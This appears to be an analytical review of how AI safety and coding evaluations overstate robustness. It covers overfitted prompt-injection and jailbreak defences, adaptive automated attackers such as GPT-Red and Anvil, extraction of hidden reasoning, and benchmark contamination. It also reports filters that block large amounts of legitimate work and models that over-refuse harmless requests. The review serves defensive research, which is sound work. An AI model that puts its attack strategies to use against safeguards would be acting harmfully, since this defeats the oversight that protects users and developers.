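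To check the tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. If none of the faulty problems could be solved from the description alone, no model could score above 83.6 percent without guessing or prior knowledge, so the best models may have been close to that limit.

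Prior knowledge helped some models past these faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, with up to 15 turns to adjust its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI didn't publish how many, and it had no comparable set of new problems, so its audit can't show how much of the score came from memory.

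Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem for long either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes passed. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3 percent came from broken tasks. Epoch AI, an independent research organization, still runs 484 of the older benchmark's problems, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

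Repeated development is easier to document in red teaming because some researchers report which cases guided their design. The main comparisons in *Blind, Not Weak* held up on new requests disguised with the same attacks, while many of the repairs in *P2Patch* failed once an attacker could look for new ways around them. A defence can therefore pass a test on new requests and still be overfitted to the attacks used to develop it.

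## Experiments on defences tuned to known attacks

An attacker that remembers what worked in earlier test cases keeps returning to it, so most of its successes come from a few attack families (groups of attacks that rest on the same idea). A developer who repairs a model against only this attacker learns mostly about those families. When the developer fixes them and runs the same attacker again, the attack success rate (ASR) falls. Part of the fall comes from hardening that would also stop other attackers, and the rest comes from fitting the defence to this one.

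Suppose there are ten attack families, each of which succeeds in 60 percent of attempts. A persistent attacker makes 80 percent of its attempts with two of them, roughly the concentration in PIMiner's library, and spreads the rest over the other eight. The developer's repair blocks those two families completely and lowers the success rate of the other eight to 45 percent. If the attacker keeps using the same mix of attacks, its overall success rate falls from 60 to 9 percent. For an attacker that uses all ten families equally, the rate falls only to 36 percent. A developer who tests the repair with the first attacker therefore measures a 51-point improvement, although the improvement against the second is only 24 points.

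In general, if family i makes up a share wᵢ of an attacker's attempts, and the repair lowers its success rate from sᵢ to sᵢ′, the measured improvement is

Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − sᵢ′)

If another attacker divides its attempts differently among the attack families, the same repair can give a different sum. The two sums are sure to match only if the repair works equally well against every family or both attackers divide their attempts in the same way.

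An attacker that keeps learning may eventually move on to other families of attack. OpenAI saw this when it trained attackers and defenders together. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. A developer who measured the success rate during a dip would have thought the defender much safer than it was. With a frozen library of attacks, the attacker can't add new strategies, so the success rate may stay low.

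### Training on one attacker's successes

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested this mechanism on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for success, then trained the defender on these attacks and a set of standard ones. The attacker's examples concentrated on two templates, because once one formulation worked, the reward favored close variants of it.

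Training the defender lowered the average ASR of attack families it hadn't seen from 33.3 to 19.6 percent, but the ASR of one of those families rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. He and colleagues say the training failed to improve robustness to unseen strategies, which seems too strong given the average. The increase on the one family could also be chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors on 420 cases if the two measurements are treated as separate samples.

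Some of the average improvement may come from the model getting less done, rather than from resistance to attacks. With no attack present, it completed 49.5 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9 percent, and a model that completes fewer tasks may also carry out fewer injected instructions. An attacker that searched for new attacks against the trained model still succeeded in 16 of 40 cases (40.0 percent), down from 23 (57.5 percent).

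Teaching the defender to check each planned action against the user's request helped much more. This check doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so it should be less likely to overfit to particular attack families. The average attack success rate on unseen families fell to 4.19 percent, and the searching attacker's success rate fell to 27.5 percent.

He and colleagues also rewarded the attacker for variety, giving extra reward to attacks whose strategy earlier strategies couldn't explain well. They divided each attacker's training into five phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on an unseen family. With the extra reward, the ASR fell from 50 percent after the first phase to 20 percent after the last. Without it, the ASR rose from 20 to 25 percent. The support for variety is weaker than the drop suggests, because the run with the extra reward ended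 at the same 20 percent where the other run started.

The complete method combines the variety reward, the check against the user's request, and reinforcement learning for the defender. It kept the attack success rate below 10 percent for each of six adaptive attacks on two models. This is a good result, but the check may account for most of it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers had already run into the problem with image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool. Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke published defences that had looked strong in their developers' own tests. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images didn't protect it from new alterations. Generating new attacks against the current model at every training step worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

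In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs, and some use a hidden test to detect tampering. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. When Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence and adapted it to the design, the success rate exceeded 90 percent for most of them.

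Their main automated attack on AI agents keeps a pool of earlier attempts, with a score and written feedback for each. A language model uses a selection of these to write new attempts, up to 800 per scenario. The static attack used for comparison is a single published template. Some of the results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, were:

| System | ASR, static template | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
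|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (Llama-3.3 trained against known attacks) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

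The first two rows show the clearest sign of overfitting, because MetaSecAlign is the same Llama model with extra training against template attacks. That training cut the attack success rate by 30 points on the static template but by only 4 under adaptive search.

The training did make the model somewhat harder to attack, raising the median number of queries to a first success from 14 to 37. If each query were an independent try, the chance of success per query would have fallen from about 4.8 to 1.9 percent, a reduction of about 60 percent. The static test suggested a reduction of 86 percent. The search learns from earlier queries, so the 60 percent is only a rough figure, but it suggests that the training helped, though less than the static test indicated.

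A large gap between static and adaptive results can appear even when a defence isn't overfitted. GPT-5 Mini had no added defence, yet the static template never worked on it and the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. Any defence tested on GPT-5 Mini with that template would have shown an ASR of zero even if it did nothing. The template may be too weak for newer models, or OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 Mini on something similar. The problem with Spotlighting is different, because it barely reduced the static template's success on Gemini and so had little protection to lose under adaptive attack.

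PIGuard reduced the search's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points on the four models that Nasr and colleagues tried, but the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74 to 39 percent. A filter can stop many attacks by interrupting a lot of legitimate work, which the attack success rate alone doesn't show.

### More tries or better attacks

An adaptive attack usually gets many more tries than a static one, and more tries raise the ASR even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Repeating one fixed template on the same scenario would probably help less than trying varied attacks, because the template's failures tend to have the same cause. Nasr and colleagues didn't also run their search without feedback for the same number of queries, so we can't tell from their results how much of the increase in ASR came from adaptation.

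*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that, across four defences and two models, letting the attacker retry raised the attack success rate by 8 to 40 points. On Qwen, one of the two models, most of that increase remained even when the attacker never saw the target's responses. In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, however, attackers won only when they could see their own history. The value of feedback therefore seems to depend heavily on the target and the task.

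Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. MELON stopped some attacks on Llama-3.3, but the search still succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's design, the success rate rose to 95 percent.

The choice of test cases can also widen the gap between static and adaptive results. He et al. tested the undefended Qwen model and seven defences, and found that the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7 percent under static attacks and 41.8 percent under adaptive ones. But they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable to them. Some of the 20-point difference probably comes from this selection.

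Defences can also fail on new kinds of attack when the attacker gets no extra tries. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three publicly released filters to flag about 1 percent of harmless prompts on one benchmark, then kept those thresholds fixed for other kinds of attack. The filters missed between 1 and 97 percent of attacks, depending on the filter and the kind of attack. They scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless, so the scores would have given a developer no warning. Some of those attacks may be harder for any filter to catch, but the miss rate on one benchmark was a poor guide to the miss rates on other kinds of attack.

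Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, and its results show how learning can confound a comparison. Participants attacked the same task with and without a filter called PromptGuard. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3 percent without the filter and 23.8 percent with it.

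A filter that only blocks attacks shouldn't make a model easier to attack. More skilled people may have attacked the defended version, or participants may have reused what worked on the undefended one. Nasr and colleagues warn that participants' skill varied widely and that some repeated the same submission. Comparing success rates per submission is therefore a poor way to measure the filter's effect.

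At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the automated search faced, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 percent. A developer who had tuned a defence to the automated search would still have had good reason to worry about human attackers.

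### Training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

Attackers that OpenAI trained against a single defender tended to settle on a few strategies, so the company trained GPT-Red against many defenders. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train each main model since GPT-5.2.

Training against an attacker that keeps improving seems to produce better defenders. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI compared it with training against fixed attackers, including one that could refine its attacks by querying the defender. The defender trained against the improving attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. However, OpenAI measured robustness with benchmarks for direct prompt injection, and five of the six it describes consist of attacks from GPT-Red. Those five favour a defender trained against a similar attacker.

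OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways that differ in how closely they resemble its training. The table ranks the main tests of indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives through a tool or a document, from most to least independent of the training attacker:

| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of attacks from the 2025 challenge | People | The attackers and the scenarios | All attacks failed |
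| Agentic coding | GPT-Red | The whole domain | Resisted more than 50 percent |
| New attacks in the challenge's scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to the target | The scenarios | ASR below 4 percent |
| Held-out datasets in familiar domains | GPT-Red | The datasets | Resisted more than 50 percent |
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | GPT-Red | The individual attacks | Resisted more than 50 percent |

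Only the first test used attacks from outside OpenAI's training system. The other four used the same attacker as the training, so their order depends on how unfamiliar the tasks were. Across the three sets of held-out attacks, scenarios and domains, the highest resistance was 89 percent.

The replayed human attacks are the most independent test but probably also the weakest. People wrote them for older models and couldn't revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted. The automatic grader recorded one successful attack, but a human check found that the grader was wrong. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning scores are too close to perfect to distinguish one model from another. A model can therefore resist every old attack and still be seriously vulnerable to new ones.

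Testing a model on stronger attacks than it was trained on is a more demanding check. OpenAI measured how often each GPT-Red attack succeeded against a defender over several trials. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half, so the model couldn't pass by memorizing attacks or by learning to resist only easy ones.

But both halves came from the same attacker and probably share many of its strategies. Some of the strong attacks would also have done worse on any new model, because a high score in a few trials is partly luck and attacks that GPT-Red fitted to one defender don't always work on another. A comparison with a similar model trained without GPT-Red's attacks would show how much of the resistance came from training on them.

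In the exercise with an attack success rate below 4 percent, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which makes the exercise a stronger test than replaying earlier attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna.

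The 4 percent can't be compared directly with the success rates on the held-out sets, which ranged from 11 to nearly 50 percent. At least one of those sets contains attacks chosen because they were strong, while the 4 percent is an average over attempts of all kinds. OpenAI also notes that errors in labels and grading can prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Even so, the held-out sets show that GPT-5.6 still had many weaknesses that its attacker could exploit.

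The gains were very large on some kinds of direct attack. For one family that OpenAI's trained attackers had discovered, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. OpenAI fixed a serious weakness, but one would expect the model to be most closely fitted to the attacker it trained against on this kind of attack. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

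None of these tests used an independent attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6. The replayed attacks came from independent people who had no chance to respond to the new model, and GPT-Red, which could respond, had supplied the training attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes broader testing of its safeguards by human experts and outside groups, along with more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for jailbreaks that work on many requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a fix and tests again. This is a sensible way to fix known failures, but a successful retest shows only that the reported attack, or something close to it, no longer works.

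### A stronger attacker after a clean result

Tests at Google DeepMind show that a model's strong defence against known attacks can quickly fail when the attacker changes. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that human attacks transferred from a public competition succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models. They then built an attacker from 16 agents that share notes and their best attempts while working on a scenario. Each agent can test 20 attacks, for a total of 320.

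The test has 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an AI agent use a tool that has nothing to do with the user's request. Most of these actions are harmless, so a model can't pass just by refusing dangerous requests. With up to 150 queries per scenario, three attackers based on weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, although a later comparison in the paper lists the model's resistance to one of these attackers as 99.1 percent instead of 100. An attacker based on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios with 150 queries and in 34 with the full 320.

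By the rule of three, no successes in 100 independent scenarios would put an attacker's true success rate below about 3 percent. That limit could be correct for the weaker attackers, but the strongest one did more than four times as well with the same number of queries. A developer therefore can't use one attacker's lack of success to set an upper limit on another's success rate. These results don't show that Gemini 4 Argon was overfitted to weaker attackers, because a stronger attacker should succeed more often even against a defence that generalizes well.

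Kurakin and colleagues also tested the effect of memory by letting the attacker update its library of strategies after each success and use them on later scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker's success rate was 65 percent with an empty library that never changed and 95 percent with the updated one. A weaker attacker also gained 30 points, rising from 9 to 39 percent. The tables don't include the spread across repeated campaigns, so the exact gain is uncertain.

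A frozen library built by attacking an older Gemini model helped much less. It raised the weaker attacker's success rate by 18 points and the strongest attacker's by only 1. The strongest attacker apparently benefited from lessons about the model it was attacking, but hardly at all from lessons about an older one. If a developer repairs a model and tests it with a library frozen before the repair, the ASR may therefore be low only because the library is out of date.

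### A defender that learns from a development set

A defender can also carry lessons from one test to the next. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment in which a coding agent, GPT 6.1 Sol, had 12 hours to improve a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed. The agent wrote example conversations, trained the model on them, measured the result and tried again. Every attempt started from the same altered model, so only the agent's lessons carried over.

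The agent could test without limit on 338 development questions. Another 337 were held back until the agent had chosen a final version. Both sets contained harmful and harmless requests, and a separate model graded every answer three times. A version was eligible only if its refusal rate on harmless requests was no more than five percentage points above the altered model's.

On the holdout questions, the number of judgments that found harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 to 1 of 663. The official version of Gemma had 26 such judgments. Refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348 judgments, or 7.2 percent, which exceeded the five-point limit. The agent had selected a version that met this limit on the development questions.

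The test is smaller than the number of judgments suggests, because each answer received three grades. The 663 judgments cover only 221 harmful requests, and the 348 cover 116 harmless ones. Even if the model gave no harmful assistance on 221 independent requests, that would only put the true rate below about 1.4 percent. For the refusals, a 95 percent Wilson interval based on 116 requests runs from about 4 to 13 percent, so the true rate could be within the limit.

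The agent may have overfitted the refusal limit by choosing the best of many attempts, or the holdout result may have been bad luck. Using the holdout set only once was still worthwhile, because the development score alone would not have shown the problem. The large fall in harmful assistance held up on new questions, so the agent hadn't just taught the model to refuse the development questions.

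The experiment doesn't show how the repaired model would handle an attacker, because both sets of questions came from the same two public collections, XSTest and StrongREJECT, and nobody rewrote them to get around the model's new refusals. GPT 6.1 Sol, the agent that designed the repair, may also have seen these collections in training, so the holdout questions may not have been entirely new to it.

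## What deployed safeguards show about replayed and fresh attacks

The developer of a deployed safeguard can count how often real attackers get past it and compare that with its own test results. Anthropic did this in 2026 for the classifiers (models that screen messages and block harmful ones) that stop users from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's results, gives separate measures of how the classifiers improved against replays of a fixed set of attacks, fresh attacks by an automated system called Anvil, and attempts in real traffic.

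Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic system, Investigator Agent. It starts many Claude sessions at once, and each sends requests to the target, reads the replies and revises its approach. The sessions run independently, so a lesson from one probably reaches another only if researchers supply it as a starting strategy. Anvil's sessions should therefore be closer to independent trials than the cases in a PIMiner campaign, but they all use the same underlying model and sometimes the same starting strategies.

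### Three measures of one safeguard

Anthropic's tests used mathematics, science and programming tasks. A leak counted only if it revealed enough of the hidden reasoning to reach a preset severity threshold.

| Measure | Target model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks missed in static replay | Not given | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
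| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The miss rate in static replay fell by a factor of 79, while Anvil needed only 3.0 to 3.4 times as many requests. These figures count different things, so the roughly 25-fold gap between them doesn't measure how much the replay test exaggerated the improvement. A replayed attack is already fully developed, whereas one of Anvil's requests may be only a step towards an attack. If the figures count requests per session and every request has the same chance of success, that chance fell from about 0.026 to 0.008 percent on Opus 5.5. Both numbers are far from the replay rates. A classifier can stop nearly all finished attacks even when an attacker needs only about three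 times as many requests as before to develop a new one.

The replay rate also depends on how much the developer already knew about the attacks. 智东西 doesn't say whether Anthropic trained the classifiers on the attacks it replayed. If it did, the 0.4 percent partly reflects memorization of those attacks.

The success rate of attacks in real traffic depends on who keeps trying. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts. Half of them copy a public trick that works 30 percent of the time, and the other half come from skilled attackers who succeed 10 percent of the time, so the overall rate is 20 percent. A new classifier then stops the trick completely but does nothing against the skilled attackers. They still succeed 50 times, so the overall rate falls to 5 percent if the copiers keep trying but only to 10 percent if they give up.

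The 0 percent for Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret because 智东西 doesn't give the number of attempts. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent after 30 independent attempts without a success, but only 0.1 percent after 3,000. The rate also leaves out any attacker Anthropic doesn't notice, since it can count only the attempts it recognizes.

### What the common direction supports

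All three measures improved, which is good evidence that the defences became better at stopping attacks outside the fixed set. If Anthropic had only fitted its classifiers to that set, the replay rate would have fallen while the other two measures stayed about the same.

The fall in real-world success is weaker evidence that the classifiers alone were responsible. Anthropic warns that it also improved its defences in other ways over the same period, so its work with Anvil can't account for the whole fall. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one change from that year, though not necessarily one that Anthropic had in mind. Since June, Claude has assessed the safety of its own conversations right after responding. On Fable 5, this caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive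 rate of 1 percent. Anthropic uses these assessments as an extra layer of defence and to improve its other classifiers.

Anthropic also reports that real-world attack success fell as results in the Anvil tests improved. But any two measures that improve over the same months will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Fable 5.1 is the only model with both an Anvil figure and a traffic figure. For Opus, the Anvil tests used version 5.5 and the traffic came from version 5.

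The Anvil figures also have a weakness, because Anthropic used Anvil to improve the safeguards as well as to test them. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red had the same problem. Real attackers are the only ones in the table that Anthropic didn't choose, so the traffic figures help check for overfitting to Anvil. The Anvil figures, in turn, don't depend on which users happened to attack that month. Because the measures have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than an equally large improvement in one measure alone.

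A modest rise in the number of requests can also have a large effect when other defences monitor them. Suppose each request carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting the attacker's account closed. About 27 percent of attackers would last for 2,631 requests, but only about 1 percent would last for 9,003. Multiplying the number of requests by 3.4 therefore cuts the share of attackers who get that far by a factor of 24. Attackers can open new accounts, so the real effect would be smaller, but the same improvement could change Anvil's costs and its real-world success by very different factors.

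Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran Anvil with the target's safeguards on and off and changed nothing else, so any difference in the results must come from the safeguards. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and the largest increase in cost was 28-fold. Anvil still got the protected Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks, so the safeguards made attacks much more expensive but did not prevent most of them. However, these tests used different classifiers from the ones that protect hidden reasoning, and they measured the total effect of having safeguards rather than the gain from one version to the next.

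### A bank of 79 sessions

A full search with Anvil took about a day, which is slow for a team that wants to compare many versions of a classifier. Anthropic therefore built a bank of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Testing with the bank took three hours and ranked the versions by strength in the same order as the full search.

The bank falls between a replay and a fresh search because every session starts from a known strategy, but Anvil can still adapt its requests to the target's replies. Starting from a known strategy probably saves most of the time a fresh search would need to find a promising idea. The number of requests therefore measures the effort of adapting a known strategy, which may be less than the effort of discovering one.

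It isn't surprising that the ranking survived, since rankings also held up when researchers rebuilt image test sets, even where the scores changed. The match is stronger evidence if Anthropic compared more versions. If it compared three, a test unrelated to the full search would produce the same order by chance one time in six, and if it compared five, one time in 120.

Seventy-nine sessions are enough to detect a threefold change if they are independent. Under the earlier assumption that every request has the same chance of success, the 95 percent range for the halfway point extends from about 29 percent below the measured figure to 36 percent above it. For Opus 5.5, that gives roughly 1,900 to 3,600 requests for the early version and 6,400 to 12,200 for the current one. If many sessions share a strategy, they provide less information than 79 independent sessions would. With an effective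 sample size of 20, the ranges would be about 1,250 to 4,800 and 4,300 to 16,500, which overlap slightly. Pairing the results session by session would make the comparison more precise.

A bank like this can go out of date, as the frozen library built on an older Gemini model did. If Anthropic patched its classifiers against the 79 pairings, a later version could move up the ranking by resisting only those strategies. The day-long search could reveal this, but the three-hour test probably couldn't.

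### Anvil against human experts

In Anthropic's test of the safeguards on hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, 1/235 as many as human experts needed. The experts sent about 2.04 million requests and found theirs after about 102,200. Anvil sent 132,000 requests in total, across about 649 sessions.

The ratio of 235 is very uncertain because it compares one waiting time with another. If each request has a fixed chance of success, luck alone would make the waiting times of two equally good attackers differ by a factor of at least 39 about one time in twenty. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 9,200. Anvil's later results are better evidence. By the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks that Anvil and the experts obtained were about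 equally severe.

Anvil, Anthropic's automated system, also did better than human testers against the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In one bounty program, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap compares Anvil's results with the best human submissions from bounties that ran between April and September 2026. Across the same eight questions and three generations of classifier, Anvil won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking 24 to 48 hours.

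The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because each question appears three times, successive classifiers probably share weaknesses, and one good strategy may work on many pairs. But the result is so one-sided that the attackers clearly differed in strength. The human testers had found nothing on half of the questions in seven weeks, but a stronger attacker did much better, as with Gemini 4 Argon.

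Anthropic's best system before Anvil succeeded on 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks. Anvil succeeded on 118 with a similar budget, so at least 43 tasks that had looked secure against the older system were vulnerable to the new one.

In another cybersecurity comparison, outside experts tested 22 combinations of task and model and reported breaking 11. Anthropic checked the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used another model with weaker or no safeguards to write or run attack code. Anthropic counted an attack only if the protected model carried out every step, which left two successes. Anvil broke all 24 combinations in the full set, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

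The strict rule is the right one for measuring what a safeguard stops. But real attackers can use as many other models as they like, so someone who wants to know whether a protected model makes a real attack easier may learn more from the 11 reported successes than from the two that passed the strict rule.

Anvil's success rate doesn't predict how often outsiders will succeed. Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, and Anvil can use Claude without the usual safeguards. When the attacking model's safeguards were on, they blocked up to 97 percent of Anvil's sessions. An outsider would also need a way around those safeguards or another capable model.

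### Estimating the strategies nobody found

Anthropic also compared the strategies that Anvil and the human testers used in the biology tests. Claude summarized samples of both sides' records and sorted the attacks into 54 clusters. Of these, 30 contained attacks from both sides, 18 contained attacks only from the humans, and 6 contained attacks only from Anvil.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half the second batch is marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

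Here, the human testers had found 30 of Anvil's 36 strategies, or 83 percent. If Anvil's strategies are a fair sample of all the strategies that exist, the humans' 48 are also about 83 percent of the total. That gives

48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6

or about 58 strategies. Since the two sides found 54 between them, about four remain unseen. The small numbers make this uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold, and anything from none to about eight would be reasonable.

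The estimate assumes that a strategy the humans found is no more likely than any other to turn up in Anvil's records. This is probably false, because some ideas are easier for anyone to think of, and Claude learned from human-written text, which may well include published attacks. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from. Anvil's sessions also resemble one another, since more than 84 percent of those in the cybersecurity tests contained the same general search pattern.

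Shared habits make the estimate too low because they increase the overlap without reducing the number of undiscovered strategies. Suppose another 40 strategies exist that neither the human testers nor Claude would ever think to try. The counts would still be 30, 18 and 6, and the formula would give about four unseen strategies when there were at least 40.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the two sides' discoveries go together. Among strategies the humans found, the odds that Anvil found them too are 30 to 18. Among those the humans missed, the odds are 6 to U, where U is the number that neither side found. If θ (theta) is the first odds divided by the second, then

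U = θ × (18 × 6 / 30) = 3.6θ

If people's discoveries and Anvil's are unrelated, θ is 1 and about four strategies remain undiscovered. If θ is 5, about 18 remain, and if θ is 10, about 36 do. The 54 known strategies could therefore be 94 percent of the total or only 60 percent. The data can't settle this, because calculating θ requires knowing how many strategies nobody has found. If people and Anvil specialized in different kinds of attack, θ could be below 1 and the estimate of four would be too high. That seems unlikely, because there are many reasons for them to find the same strategies.

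The estimate also depends on how Claude grouped the attacks. Suppose ten of the 30 shared clusters each contained two distinct strategies, one used only by the humans and one used only by Anvil. Splitting them would leave 20 shared strategies, 28 used only by humans and 16 used only by Anvil. For the same attacks, the formula would then give a total of about 86 strategies, with 22 unseen. Strategies also differ in how much harm they can do. The six that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only the humans found, so even a few unseen strategies could include some of the most effective ones.

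### Two contests with different results

Two earlier contests show that a clean result may not hold when more people attack. In 2024, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on written rules about what a model may and may not discuss. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguard on every forbidden question in the test, and none of them found one. In February 2025, one of the 339 participants in a public round found a universal jailbreak.

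The two rounds tested different systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. The company then built an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A filter that blocks more requests is usually harder to get past, so the updated version may have been weaker. It was about as robust as the prototype against artificially generated attacks, but that result doesn't rule out a difference against people who keep revising their approach.

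The contests don't show that it was weaker either. If each participant independently had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would find none 58 percent of the time. The two results could therefore easily occur if both systems were equally strong. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in the group of 183 only puts each participant's chance of success below about 1.6 percent, and the later rate of about 0.3 percent is well within that limit.

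A very low success rate per person still matters after release, because many more people can try. With the same 1 in 339 chance, a thousand independent attackers would find at least one universal jailbreak about 95 percent of the time. Real participants differ greatly in skill and effort, so the average rate is only a rough guide to what a thousand other people would do. An attacker who succeeds may also publish the method, and then others can use it without having to find it themselves.

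Anthropic's later classifiers also withstood human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. The system refused only 0.05 percent of production traffic, so it wasn't blocking large numbers of ordinary requests.

By the latest bounty round in 2026, human testers had submitted a few candidate universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's biology classifiers. Anthropic compared the best two with three that Anvil had found, and Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. These candidates are templates that work on several questions with small adjustments. The earlier test set a harder standard, detailed answers to all eight questions, so the classifiers might still have passed it despite these candidates.

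## Test designs that make the results generalise

Rerunning the whole campaign from a fresh start is the most direct way to find out how much a red-team result depends on luck. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) did this 18 times for each system to test whether a language model that grades answers is harder to fool when the answer is labeled as tool output. In each run, an attacker model had seven turns to find one piece of text that would make the grader give a non-answer a good mark. The attacker practiced on 20 questions, and Gros and Gleave then scored its best text on 60 others.

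When GPT-5.4 graded school mathematics with the plainest prompt, the attack success rate averaged 28 percent, with a standard deviation of 36 points across runs. In some runs the attacker found a very successful attack, and in others it found nothing. The two-state model has nearly the same average and spread, 27.5 percent and 34 points. The 18 runs produced 1,080 graded answers, so the usual formula would give a standard error of 1.4 points. The spread between runs gives 36/√18, or 8.5 points, which is six times as large.

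Part of that spread comes from using three attacker models, with six runs each. Each run also used the same text on all 60 questions, which probably makes the results within a run more correlated than a library of strategies would. Still, in this case a single run would have been almost useless for predicting the next one.

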